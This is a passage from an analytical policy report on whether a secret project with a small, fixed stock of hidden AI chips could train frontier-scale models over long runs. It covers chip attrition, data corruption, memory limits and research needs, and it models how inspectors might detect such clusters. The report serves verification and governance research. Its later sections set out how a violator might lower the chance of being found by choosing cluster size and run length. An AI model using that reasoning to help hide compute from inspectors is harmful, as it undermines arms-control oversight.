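Real losses must be lower, because most interruptions destroy nothing. Meta's 419 interruptions included software bugs, network faults and unplanned maintenance. Even after a GPU error, the chip is often still usable. Nvidia's error codes distinguish faults that require restarting the program from those that require resetting the GPU or rebooting the server. On Delta, one such fault made a server unavailable for 23 hours, until a reboot fixed it. Recent GPUs can also replace a faulty row of memory with a spare, although the spares eventually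 run out.

The annual rate of about 9% that Tom's Hardware published covers only the 220 failures of GPUs, NVLink and GPU memory in the Llama run. This still overstates attrition, since a reset or reboot would have cleared many of those failures. Lablup describes one GPU that technicians had to replace. Its memory had been correcting more and more errors for weeks until the server could no longer detect the chip. If that was the only replacement among 504 chips in 55 days, attrition was 1.3% a year, but a single event is compatible with any rate up to about 7%.

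### Evidence from older supercomputers

Better data on permanent failures come from Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee operated from 2012 to 2019. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analyses 19,319 of its GPUs, all installed before 2016. Of these, 3,093 failed with memory errors and 1,127 by losing their connection to the server, 22% in total. Both kinds of failure often led to replacement. If every GPU had served for seven years, this would be an attrition rate of 3.5% a year. Many served for less, so the true rate was somewhat higher.

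Cooling made a large difference. *SSH-Net* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, confirms that GPUs in the top cage of a cabinet survived less well than those in the bottom cage. Goedecke explains in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that cold air entered from below. Over 95% of the GPUs in the bottom cage survived three years. After six years, survival was still above 90% for the best-placed of them and above 60% for the worst-placed, or yearly losses of at most 1.7% and 8.5%. A cluster in a poorly cooled building could therefore lose chips several times as fast as one in a proper data centre.

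The next table shows what these rates would mean for an owner who gets no new chips. The last column is for 1,000 H100s at 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic.

| Yearly attrition | Basis | Chip-years from a two-year run | Chip-years from a five-year run | Ceiling in chip-years | Years to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.00 | 5.0 | None | 3.2 |
| 1.7% | Best-cooled GPUs in Titan | 1.97 | 4.8 | 59 | 3.3 |
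| 3.5% | Titan's older GPUs overall | 1.93 | 4.6 | 29 | 3.4 |
| 9% | GPU failures in the Llama run | 1.83 | 4.0 | 11 | 3.8 |
| 17.5% | All interruptions in the Llama run | 1.69 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 4.7 |

Attrition at these rates hardly affects a two-year run, but it rules out some of the longest projects. Without failures, a thousand H100s could match the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4 in 16 years. At 9% attrition, their lifetime total could not exceed 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

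It also shortens the optimal run only slightly. If chips wear out only while they are working, the best length for a fixed stock changes from 1/g_S to

L = ln(1 + δ/g_S)/δ

With 9% hardware attrition, the longest worthwhile training run falls from 10.9 months to 10.5 if algorithms improve 3x a year, and from 30 months to 27 if they improve 1.5x a year. If algorithms stop improving, attrition becomes the main limit on run length.

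Titan is an imperfect guide, partly because its failures did not arrive at a steady rate. Min and colleagues found that lost connections were most common after about three and a half years, when one of two clusters of memory failures also occurred. A constant δ would therefore overstate losses in a two-year run on new chips. It would understate them in a run that begins on four-year-old chips, and some ungoverned chips will already be that old.

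Titan's operators could also get replacements. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) reports that the machine held 18,688 GPUs at a time and that its operators had to rework its hardware three times. Over its life, it used more than 30,000 GPUs. Fewer than half of the extra GPUs can have replaced failed ones, so the operators must have replaced many others as a precaution. Min and colleagues connect both types of failure to faulty resistors on the GPU boards. Someone with a hidden stock of a single GPU model could face a similar shared defect without a manufacturer to supply new boards.

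Newer chips may not last as long as Titan's. *Understanding the Effects of Permanent Faults in GPU's Parallelism Management* (2023) cites an industry roadmap according to which device lifetime halves with each new manufacturing process. It lists two ageing mechanisms: electromigration, in which current gradually displaces the metal in a chip's wiring, and the slow breakdown of insulating layers. Operating experience so far doesn't show a decline that steep. Goedecke notes that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server, nearly six years after the chip's release. Goedecke also notes Google's claim that eight-year-old chips of its own design are running at full load.

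The opposite claim, that a heavily used AI chip lasts three years at most, is poorly supported. Tom's Hardware attributed it to an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke traced the quotation to an anonymous investor's social media post, and suspects that it came from a service that pays insiders by the hour for confident answers. Gil Luria, a financial analyst quoted by SpaceDaily, similarly says that chips run so hot they burn out, but the only failure rate in that article is the same 9% a year from Llama. At that rate, about three quarters of the chips would still work after three years.

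### Spares and broken servers

Spare machines shorten interruptions, because a run can resume before anyone repairs the fault. The average number of servers out of action is the failure rate multiplied by the repair time. A thousand H100s fill 125 servers. If one of them fails every 50 hours and takes a day to fix, about half a server is out of action on average, so two or three spares should usually be enough. Cui and colleagues' measurements on Delta fit this estimate, since each server there was available 99.5% of the time, which would leave an average of 0.6 of 125 out of action.

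Published recommendations for spare capacity differ widely. Epoch AI calculates that a million-GPU cluster could manage with 480 spare servers, less than 0.4% of the total, if replacements took a day. Cui and colleagues simulated larger systems using Delta's record and found that they would need 5% to 20% extra capacity. Lablup's cluster kept three of its 63 servers in reserve, about 5%. For an owner with a fixed stock of chips, holding 5% in reserve would reduce training more than saving checkpoints does, since reserved chips do no training.

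Permanent losses are harder to absorb, because H100s usually come in servers of eight. The attrition formula assumes that a run loses only the chips that die, but if the owner cannot repair a server, one dead chip may also remove the seven working ones. Without repairs, at 3.5% attrition per chip, 43% of the servers would contain at least one dead chip after two years, and a two-year run would yield 1.53 chip-years per chip instead of 1.93. At 9%, it would yield 1.06, just over half the yield of a cluster without failures.

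A technician who can move working chips between damaged servers avoids most of this loss. Repair capacity therefore matters more to a long run than the chips' failure rate. An agreement that tracked replacement boards and manufacturers' repairs as well as new chips would make old hidden stocks lose working chips faster. Tracking disks, cables and power supplies would achieve much less, since any data centre needs them. Disks, network equipment and other parts that plug into the server together caused about 28% of the interruptions on Meta's 32,000-GPU job.

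### Silent data corruption

Some faulty chips keep running but produce wrong numbers without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta attributed six of the Llama interruptions to it, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. At the Llama rate, 1,000 chips would have about five such interruptions in two years. On Meta's later job, 5.5% of the interruptions involved corrupted or invalid numbers, and the same share of 350 interruptions would be about 19.

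Such faults take much longer to find than ordinary crashes. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 such interruptions to just seven servers, after investigations that took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million. Meta's engineers now find suspect servers by repeating a short piece of training under conditions that should give identical results. An owner with 125 servers instead of thousands could test them all fairly quickly.

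Ageing is a particular concern for long runs because a worn circuit can repeat its error for months, whereas a stray particle flips a bit only once. Tyagi and colleagues simulated permanent faults in the H100's design and then reproduced their effects in 7,664 training runs. The models withstood infrequent errors, but faults in certain critical circuits, or faults combined with particular number formats, could make training fail completely even at moderate error rates. Each run contained only one defect, so the experiments provide little evidence about an old cluster with several.

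Milder corruption may go unnoticed and do little harm. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) describes training models on machines with real faults. Their prediction error stayed almost identical to that of a model trained on a healthy machine, while their parameters drifted steadily away from that model's. After fine-tuning, they disagreed with the healthy machine's model no more than models that had seen the same data in a different order did.

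When corruption does damage a model, the usual remedy is to pause, find the faulty machine and go back to an earlier checkpoint, which *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes as a considerable overhead. This works only if a checkpoint from before the damage still exists. Each checkpoint at Lablup's site took about 1.3 terabytes, and stored data grew by some 510 terabytes in 55 days. Over two years, a small team would have to delete most of its checkpoints, so if corruption went undetected for a few months, the team could lose those months of training.

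### Power and the value of old chips

A cloud company may scrap a chip that still works. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), a note from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, argues that newer chips do more work per watt, so a data centre with a limited power supply earns more by replacing its old ones. Once electricity and cooling for an H100 cost more than the market price of its output, its resale value approaches zero. As an example of the efficiency gain, Goedecke cites Nvidia's B100, which reportedly does five times the work of an A100 for twice the power.

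This calculation doesn't apply to somebody who cannot buy the newer chip. If an H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws about 1.4 kilowatts, 1,000 of them use about 12 million kilowatt-hours a year. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $1 million a year, compared with the tens of millions of dollars that the chips cost new. Electricity would thus be a minor expense for a secret project that could afford the chips, even over several years.

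Chips could be used in an ungoverned cluster for longer than their commercial lifetimes suggest. For five chip designs, starting with Nvidia's V100 of 2017, Epoch AI measured the time from release to the last frontier model trained on each. The median was 3.9 years and the longest was 4.5. Luria expects chips to lose 85% to 90% of their market value within three to four years, but most of Titan's GPUs were still working at about that age. A registration scheme that covered chips only until their first owner sold them would lose track of them just as they became cheap, when they could still work for years.

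### The end of software support

Manufacturers eventually stop updating the software for old chips. In August 2025, eight years after releasing the V100, Nvidia dropped it from version 13 of CUDA, the software layer that most AI programs use to control Nvidia GPUs. A run already in progress can keep the versions it started with, but its owner loses access to later fixes, and long runs do uncover faults that only a manufacturer can repair. On Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a firmware bug switched some disks to read-only mode and stopped training.

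Old software also makes it harder to adopt new methods. Researchers write and test their programs for current chips, so anyone using older ones may have to rewrite the parts that control the hardware. New chips cause similar problems. The team that used Lablup's cluster had compilation failures early on because a widely used programming tool did not yet support the CUDA version for its B200s. If H100s, released in 2022, are supported for as long as the V100, their support will last until about 2030. A two-year run that starts in 2027 would finish before then, but a five-year run would not.

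## Memory, parallelism and research needs of a small cluster

A thousand chips running for a year perform as many operations as 12,000 chips running for a month, but the two clusters can't do all the same work. The smaller one has to move less data each second, so it keeps its chips busy more easily, though this helps little at its size. It also has a twelfth of the memory, and a year-long run leaves it no chips for experiments. These limits matter much more, because they can determine what the owner is able to build at all.

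### Less data to move

Developers divide a training run among chips in four ways. Each group of chips can take part of the text in each batch (data parallelism), some of the model's layers (pipeline parallelism) or a slice of every table of parameters (tensor parallelism). In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, different chips can also hold different sub-networks (expert parallelism). Large runs combine these methods. For example, Epoch AI reports that Falcon-180B's 4,096 GPUs formed 64 groups, which each processed part of the text and split the model eight ways by layer and eight ways within layers.

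All four methods create network traffic. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate that when groups of chips share a batch, each group must receive about two numbers per parameter before the next batch can start, almost regardless of how many groups there are. If clusters of 1,000 and 12,000 chips train the same model with the same batches and group size, each batch takes 12 times as long on the smaller cluster, so its network can be 12 times slower without delaying the run.

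Chips can also sit idle while waiting for data from their own memory. An H100 can perform about 300 multiplications of 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so it must use each number many times to stay busy. When it multiplies two square matrices, each needs roughly 900 rows and 900 columns to keep the chip fully occupied. A larger cluster splits the work into more pieces, which eventually become too small to do this.

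These two bottlenecks cause the limit of about 2 × 10^28 FLOP on efficient three-month runs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also find an absolute limit at about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, which extra chips cannot overcome because some steps have to happen one after another. Suppose a model has P parameters and trains on 20 tokens per parameter in batches of B tokens. It then needs 20 × P/B updates. Each update passes through every layer forwards and backwards, with two multiplications per layer in each direction, and each multiplication involves a minimum delay τ. The run must therefore last at least

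T = (20 × P/B) × 4 × layers × τ

With 100 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, an update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so at most about 2.2 billion updates fit into three months. With batches of 4 million tokens, that is enough to train a model with about 440 trillion parameters.

The largest possible model size P is proportional to the run duration T. Compute grows with the square of P, because a larger model also needs more text, so the limit on compute grows with the square of T. The lower limit, where utilisation starts to fall, grows in the same way. A two-year run is eight times as long as a three-month one, which raises the lower limit 64-fold, to about 10^30 FLOP.

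This extra room is useless to the owner of a few thousand chips. Reaching even 2 × 10^28 FLOP in three months would take about 2.6 million H100s at 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic. Even if the estimates are wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph stress is possible, a cluster of 1,000 chips would still be far below the limit. Its owner benefits instead from a cheaper network and simpler engineering.

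### The critical batch size

A large cluster can also finish sooner by using bigger batches and making fewer updates, but only up to a point. Each batch gives a noisy estimate of how the parameters should change, because it is only a sample of the text. A bigger batch gives a less noisy estimate, which allows a bigger update. The critical batch size is roughly the size beyond which more text hardly improves the estimate.

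Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a simple formula for the improvement from one update:

improvement = maximum improvement / (1 + b_noise/b)

Here b is the batch size and b_noise is the critical size. A batch of the critical size achieves half the maximum improvement. A batch ten times larger achieves 91% of it, so ten times the computation yields only 1.8 times the progress.

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, define the critical batch size as the one at which training needs 20% more text than at the most efficient batch size. They trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the critical batch size grows with the amount of text but hardly at all with model size. Epoch AI expresses their result as 17.75 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. For a compute-optimal run of 10^24 FLOP, the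 critical batch size is then about 10 million tokens.

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size more directly. They continued training from saved copies of two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, using several batch sizes for each copy. The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 17 million tokens. This is close to the extrapolation from Zhang and colleagues, though both figures come from models far smaller than the ones at issue here.

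At 10 million tokens per batch, 10,000 H100s training the 10^24 FLOP model would update it every half second. A hundred H100s could use batches a tenth as large and update it every five or six seconds. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, moving from the critical batch size to the most efficient one saves at most a sixth of the compute, and the real saving may be near zero. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports almost identical prediction errors for batches between 256,000 and 2 million tokens.

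In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) found that small batches did as well as large ones per operation, or slightly better, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, once a setting was adjusted for the smaller batches. Some researchers used to think that very small batches were harmful. The team repeated one experiment that had supported this view and traced its result to the unadjusted setting. A small cluster therefore loses nothing by making many small updates, though it gains little.

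### How much memory a model needs

A cluster has to hold the whole model and the optimiser's data in memory, however long the training run lasts. The optimiser is the software that calculates how far to move each parameter. The usual one, Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of recent corrections and one of their squares. These averages and a precise copy of the parameter take up 12 bytes. The chips also need a 2-byte working copy of the parameter and 2 bytes for the latest correction, which makes 16 bytes per parameter.

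For a given amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. The rule of thumb known as Chinchilla scaling puts the best balance at about 20 tokens per parameter. At six operations per parameter for each token, that gives

C = 6 × P × 20P = 120 × P²

and the number of 80-gigabyte H100s needed to hold the training state is

chips = 16 × √(C/120) / (80 × 10^9)

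The last column of the table shows how long that many H100s would need for the run at 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic.

| Training compute | Parameters | Training state | H100s needed to hold it | Run duration on those H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 91 billion | 1.5 TB | 18 | 1.8 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | 289 billion | 4.6 TB | 58 | 5.5 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | 913 billion | 14.6 TB | 183 | 17.5 years |

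For ordinary models of this kind, memory limits only the smallest clusters, because ten times the compute requires only 3.2 times the memory. A cluster that can barely hold the model for a 10^25 FLOP run would need more than five years to train it, so its owner would give up or its chips would fail long before memory became the problem.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues exempts 16 H100s from monitoring. Together these chips have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to train a model with 80 billion parameters, and a compute-optimal run at that size would take 18 months. A developer with the same chips could in theory match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today by waiting several years for better algorithms and then training for 11 months. A compute-optimal model for that run would have about 62 billion parameters and would just fit in memory.

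It would also be 15 times smaller than today's compute-optimal model for 10^26 FLOP, and shrinking a model weakens its abilities. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models distilled from it. R1, with 37 billion active parameters, scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. A version with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. The waiting plan depends on a fifteenfold reduction, which may be possible.

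Real memory needs are somewhat higher than the table shows, because the chips must also store intermediate results between the forward and backward passes. If these don't fit, the software can discard and recompute them. Repeating the whole forward pass adds a third to the work, which could easily cancel what a small cluster gains from lighter data traffic. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph leave this out of their model because very large clusters have plenty of memory.

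### Smaller models, coarser numbers and mixtures of experts

An owner short of memory can train a smaller model on more text. Under Chinchilla scaling, the part of the prediction error that training can still remove falls with the sixth root of compute. If model size and amount of text contribute to that error in the same way, then making the model k times smaller at the same compute is as bad as keeping only this share of the compute:

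share = (2 / (k^(1/3) + k^(−1/3)))^6

Training a model half the best size is equivalent to losing 15% of the compute, a modest loss for halving the memory. At a quarter of the best size the loss is 46%, and at a tenth it is 80%. A smaller model also needs more text, and more updates if the batches stay the same size, but a small cluster with plenty of time can manage the extra updates.

Switching the arithmetic from 16 to 8 bits has a limited effect on memory, because most of the 16 bytes belong to the optimiser and stay the same. The optimiser needs precise numbers because each update changes a parameter only slightly, and rounding can erase the change. Storing the two running averages in 2 bytes each would reduce the total to 12 bytes.

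A simpler optimiser saves more memory. Adafactor replaces one of Adam's averages with row and column sums for each weight matrix and drops the other, while plain gradient descent stores neither. Either would halve the 16 bytes per parameter. Marek and colleagues found that both work well with small batches, although plain gradient descent does badly with large ones. Software can also keep part of the training state in a server's ordinary memory, which is larger but slower. The table's chip counts are therefore a rough guide, and a regulator should not assume from them that a smaller cluster can't train a given model.

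Mixture-of-experts models, by contrast, need much more memory, because the chips must hold every parameter even though each token uses only a few. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph adapt the formula by dividing by a sparsity factor E, the ratio of total to active parameters:

C = 120 × P²/E

For a given amount of compute, P and the memory requirement then grow with the square root of E. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think it is unclear how far developers should increase sparsity, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro fits their formula almost exactly. It has 1.6 trillion total parameters, 33 times the number of active ones, and was trained on about 20 tokens per total parameter.

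At 16 bytes per parameter, V4-Pro's training state would take up 25.6 terabytes, the memory of 320 H100s. Counting only compute, 100 H100s could repeat its pre-training in a little over three years. But they have only 8 terabytes of memory, or 5 bytes per parameter, so none of the savings described so far would make the training state fit unless much of it moved to slower memory. Anyone who downloads V4-Pro and wants to continue training all of its parameters faces the same problem.

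The owner of 100 chips could choose a smaller or less sparse design, but would lose part of the efficiency that made V4-Pro so good for its compute. Memory therefore limits which algorithmic advances a small cluster can adopt, even when the methods are published, and a longer training run doesn't remove that limit.

### Experiments and failed attempts

Before the final training run, developers train many small models to compare designs and data, and use the results to predict how a large one will perform. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that prediction error is useful for such forecasts. If the final run takes a year, an experiment with 1% of its compute occupies the whole cluster for about three and a half days, and 20 such experiments take more than two months.

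Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took up only 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. They estimate shares of 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, over 12-month periods ending in 2025. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Epoch AI excludes the "derisking runs" that prepare for final runs from OpenAI's share. These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so final runs probably made up a larger share of computing operations.

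If the owner of 1,000 H100s divided two years of computing time the way OpenAI does, only 70 days would be left for final runs. That is enough for 6 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 6.2 × 10^25 if a single run used the full two years. MiniMax's division would leave 165 days, enough for 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A project with years of computing time may therefore have a final run of ordinary length.

Followers should need fewer experiments, since they can copy what has worked for others. MiniMax's higher share fits this, but Z.ai's doesn't, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% if Denain and Wu leave out its video models. Copying does sometimes work. Epoch AI mentions that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Both Chinese companies, though, were trying to compete with the best models. A secret project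 aimed only at a fixed capability could follow a published recipe and would probably spend a much larger share on its final run.

A project that needs its own discoveries is in a worse position. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models algorithmic progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, a group with equally good staff and a hundredth of the leader's compute would progress at 13% of the leader's pace. The exponents are assumptions, so this figure is only a rough illustration.

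The compute in a final run can therefore understate a leading company's advantage. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 FLOP costs about $56 million on H100s at 50% utilisation with 8-bit arithmetic, or four times that at 25% utilisation with 16-bit arithmetic. Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, most of it for research and development. A thousand H100s could match the training compute of such a model in about three years, but they could not match the research behind it.

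### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

The owner also has to leave time for reinforcement learning after pre-training. Leading companies seldom disclose how much of their compute goes to it. Denain and Wu count it as part of the final run. At the three companies they studied, pre-training and reinforcement learning for released models together took less than a quarter of research spending, but the split between the two is uncertain.

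Reinforcement learning takes more chip time per operation than pre-training because the model writes out long answers one token at a time, which leaves much of each chip idle. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilisation for this stage in their article and 1% to 10% in its appendix, compared with 15% to 35% for pre-training. At the middle of each range, an operation in reinforcement learning needs between two and seven times as many chip-hours as one in pre-training. If reinforcement learning used a tenth as many operations as a year of pre-training, it would add roughly three to nine months on the same cluster.

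Synthetic data takes much less compute, at least in the amounts that post-training requires. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a third of what training on it takes. Epoch AI suggests that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from its exchanges with Anthropic's Claude. Running a model like V4-Pro at 5% utilisation, 100 H100s would need about 11 days to generate that much text, and more than three years to generate 10 trillion tokens for pre-training.

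Epoch AI thinks that training on a stronger model's answers can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, and that a few billion tokens may be enough. But it doubts that this can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Followers that want strong reasoning across many subjects will probably still have to do large-scale reinforcement learning themselves.

### Errors found late

A faulty tokeniser or a badly chosen architecture usually means starting the training run again. A developer that finds such a mistake halfway through a two-month run on 12,000 chips has lost a month, while one that finds it halfway through the same computation on 1,000 chips has lost a year. The wasted chip-hours are the same, but the small developer has no other cluster on which to catch up.

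Long runs also leave fewer chances to learn. A developer that trains for three months at a time can make eight attempts in two years, each drawing on the last, while one that trains for two years at a time makes only one. It can test its methods on smaller models first, but some problems appear only at full scale.

Better algorithms reduce the time lost to a late error. Suppose the owner finds a fatal error after 12 months of a two-year run and starts again with the latest public methods. If algorithms have improved 3x in that year, the new run needs eight months to reach the same capability and finishes four months earlier than the original would have. With 1.5x progress it needs 16 months and finishes four months late, and with no progress it finishes a full year late. A late error causes the longest delay when algorithms improve slowly, which is also when a long run is most worthwhile.

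## Detection over time and the run length that rules assume

Training on fewer chips for longer makes a cluster easier to overlook on any given day but gives inspectors more days to find it, and the net effect on detection depends on how they look. A smaller cluster draws less power, needs less cooling and employs fewer people. But a thousand H100s reach 10^25 FLOP in 117 days, while a hundred take 3.2 years, so inspectors have ten times as long to find a cluster a tenth the size.

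### Random inspections of registered chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that AI chips save a fingerprint of their memory at random moments. While a chip is training a model, its memory holds some of that model's parameters. An inspector who later picks that chip can read the fingerprint and require the owner to show which training run produced it. One chip is enough to expose an illegal run, so the inspector only has to check a random sample.

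Suppose the run uses a share b of the owner's chips, the inspector checks s chips while it lasts, and every chip in the run holds a fingerprint. The chance of catching the run is

1 − (1 − b)^s

An owner who trains on 1/k as many chips for k times as long makes each check less likely to succeed, but the inspector now has time for k times as many checks. The chance becomes

1 − (1 − b/k)^(k × s)

On average, the inspector still picks b × s chips from the run, whatever k is. Shavit started from a 90% chance of detection and tried values of k up to 100 and of b up to 20%, and the chance never fell by as much as 5%. The owner gains most when b is 20%. A run ten times as long then lowers the chance from 90% to 87.6%, and one a hundred times as long lowers it to 87.3%, which is too little to justify the wait.

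The required number of checks is manageable. At full 16-bit speed, 314 H100s reach about 10^25 FLOP in a year. If they are hidden among 100,000 registered chips, each saving a fingerprint every ten days on average, an inspector has to check 771 chips over the year for a 90% chance of catching the run. For a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit calculates 232,000 checks a year. That would take about 232 inspectors; the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that the actual stock is now 20.2 million chips, so the work might double.

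Longer runs are also easier to detect for inspectors who measure a declared site's electricity use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a meter that can detect training when the owner claims only to be running finished models. With the best disguise the researchers found, about one run in seven was still undetected after a day, but the disguised run needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. On a fixed number of chips, that makes the run nearly twice as long, so inspectors have nearly twice as many days to detect it. Later days probably add less to the chance of detection than the first, since a disguise that has worked once may well work again.

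### Chips missing from the register

Shavit's result holds only if the inspector knows which chips exist. The inspector samples chips from a register, so will never pick an unregistered chip, however long that chip runs. Shavit acknowledges that the method therefore cannot reliably detect runs small enough to fit on older chips that governments have not located.

Nuclear inspectors have had the same problem. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), inspections concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, especially before the 1990s. Yet in every case, the weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before the country had a weapon. A slow secret project can therefore fail even if inspections miss it at first. But a nuclear programme needs large and unusual plants, whereas a few hundred AI chips fit into an ordinary building.

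Estimates of how many chips a register would miss vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Some of the other 4.5 million are probably traceable too, which leaves on the order of a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Many of those chips presumably run in ordinary commercial data centres, where a determined government could find them.

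The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. It estimates that the United States and China could together track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. A discussion of the group's *Plan A* quotes a related estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute before an agreement without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The group says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain quite uncertain. Even 0.1% of today's stock would be about 20,000 chips, enough for twenty clusters of a thousand chips each.

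### When a longer run is riskier

A simple derivation extends the argument to chips that inspectors have never listed. Its rates are invented, so it can compare cases but not predict how soon anyone would find a particular site. Let h be the daily rate of discovery. The chance that someone finds the cluster within T days is

1 − e^(−h × T)

Suppose that h depends on the number of chips, as h = c × N^m, where c and m are constants. A run with a given amount of compute takes a fixed number of chip-days, K, so T = K/N. The total risk h × T is then

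c × K × N^(m − 1)

If m is 1, the daily risk is proportional to the number of chips, so N cancels out and duration makes no difference. This is roughly what happens in Shavit's random inspections. If m is greater than 1, the daily risk rises faster than the number of chips, so a long run on few chips is safer for the violator. If m is 0, every site carries the same daily risk whatever its size, so a longer run is more dangerous.

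The table applies this to a run of 10^25 FLOP, with c set in each column so that a cluster of 1,000 H100s has a 10% chance of discovery.

| Number of H100s | Run duration | Risk grows with N² | Risk grows with N | Same risk at every site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12 days | 65% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 117 days | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.2 years | 1% | 10% | 65% |

A longer run also gives governments more time to respond. If the chance of discovery over the whole run is 90%, the chance by the halfway point is 68%. Inspectors who discover a run at its halfway point have six months to stop it if it lasts a year, but only two weeks if it lasts a month. Shavit points out that anyone holding a finished model can copy it without being noticed, so discovery after the run has ended may be too late.

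### What discovery risk does to a fixed stock

Someone with a fixed stock of hidden chips can't trade duration against cluster size in this way. Every extra month on the same chips adds both computation and risk. Suppose that discovery ends the project, that the risk exists only while the chips are training, and that the owner wants the most effective compute on average. With h now as a yearly rate, the quantity to maximise is L × e^(−(g_S + h) × L), and the optimal run length is

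L = 1/(g_S + h)

The risk of discovery thus shortens the run in the same way as faster algorithmic progress.

| Chance of discovery per year | Optimal run, 3x algorithmic progress | Optimal run, 1.5x progress | Optimal run, no progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 months | 30 months | No limit |
| 10% | 10.0 months | 23 months | 9.5 years |
| 20% | 9.1 months | 19 months | 4.5 years |
| 50% | 6.7 months | 10.9 months | 17 months |

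Detection is a weak deterrent while algorithms improve quickly, because owners already have good reason to keep their runs short. It has a much larger effect under an agreement that slows research. With algorithmic progress at 1.5x, a 20% yearly chance of discovery shortens the longest worthwhile run by 11 months.

If idle chips are just as likely to be found as working ones, waiting is no safer than training and the optimum returns to 1/g_S. Heat and power use reveal only a working cluster, but purchase records and people who know where the chips are can expose an idle one too. The effect on run length is therefore probably smaller than the table shows, although the risk of detection is no lower.

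### Evidence at different cluster sizes

Large data centres stand out mainly because of their cooling equipment, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains. *How to Catch a GPU* describes how this equipment becomes less distinctive in smaller facilities. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so such a site looks unusual from above. A thousand H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a hundred fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning.

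| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10^25 FLOP | How easy to find, without deliberate concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 130 MW | 28 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 12 days | Mostly detectable |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 117 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3.2 years | Very difficult |
| 16 | under 0.03 MW | 20 years | Probably not reliable |

The power figure for 100,000 chips comes from Scher and Thiergart, and the ratings combine the judgements in *How to Catch a GPU* with those of Scher and colleagues. The drop in detectability between 10,000 and 1,000 chips also appears in the one test that *How to Catch a GPU* cites. In that test, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four misses are little evidence, and an intelligence agency may do better than the program. But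 a site may be harder to detect if a violator conceals it, and *How to Catch a GPU* does not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

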